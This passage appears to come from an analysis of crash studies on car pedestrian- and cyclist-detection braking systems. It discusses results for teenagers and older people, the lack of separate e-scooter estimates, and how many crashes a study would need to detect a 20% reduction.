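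The finding on people aged 65 and over deserves as much attention as the one on teenagers, because the older group's share is almost as high and is based on twice as many crashes. The report's summary mentions only the teenagers. Older people usually walk slowly, so if the systems do work less well for both groups, sudden movement is unlikely to explain both results.

The study does not separate pedestrians from cyclists or people on scooters, so its data don't show whether the result for teenagers is connected to e-scooters.

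### The missing estimate for e-scooter riders

None of these studies reports separate results for e-scooter riders. Cicchino, the Volvo study and the two Swedish studies report results for cyclists, and PARTS combines scooter users with everyone else outside a vehicle. If scooter users made up 2% of the PARTS group, preventing every crash with them would change the overall result by 2 percentage points. The 95% range is 11 points wide, so the PARTS result would be much the same whether the systems recognised every e-scooter or none.

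A separate estimate for e-scooters would need many more crashes than a single city records in a year. Detecting a 20% reduction would take at least 250 crashes between cars and e-scooters if half of the cars have the system, according to the formula for the margin of error, even with an unlimited number of rear-end crashes for comparison. If only 11% of the cars have it, as in the 2025 Swedish data, the minimum is about 630. With either minimum, a system that prevents 20% of crashes would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

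Researchers would also need crash reports that distinguish standing e-scooters from seated scooters, and equipment records that show which cars can recognise them. A car that brakes for bicycles may misclassify an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian, so grouping all cars with cyclist detection could hide real differences among them.
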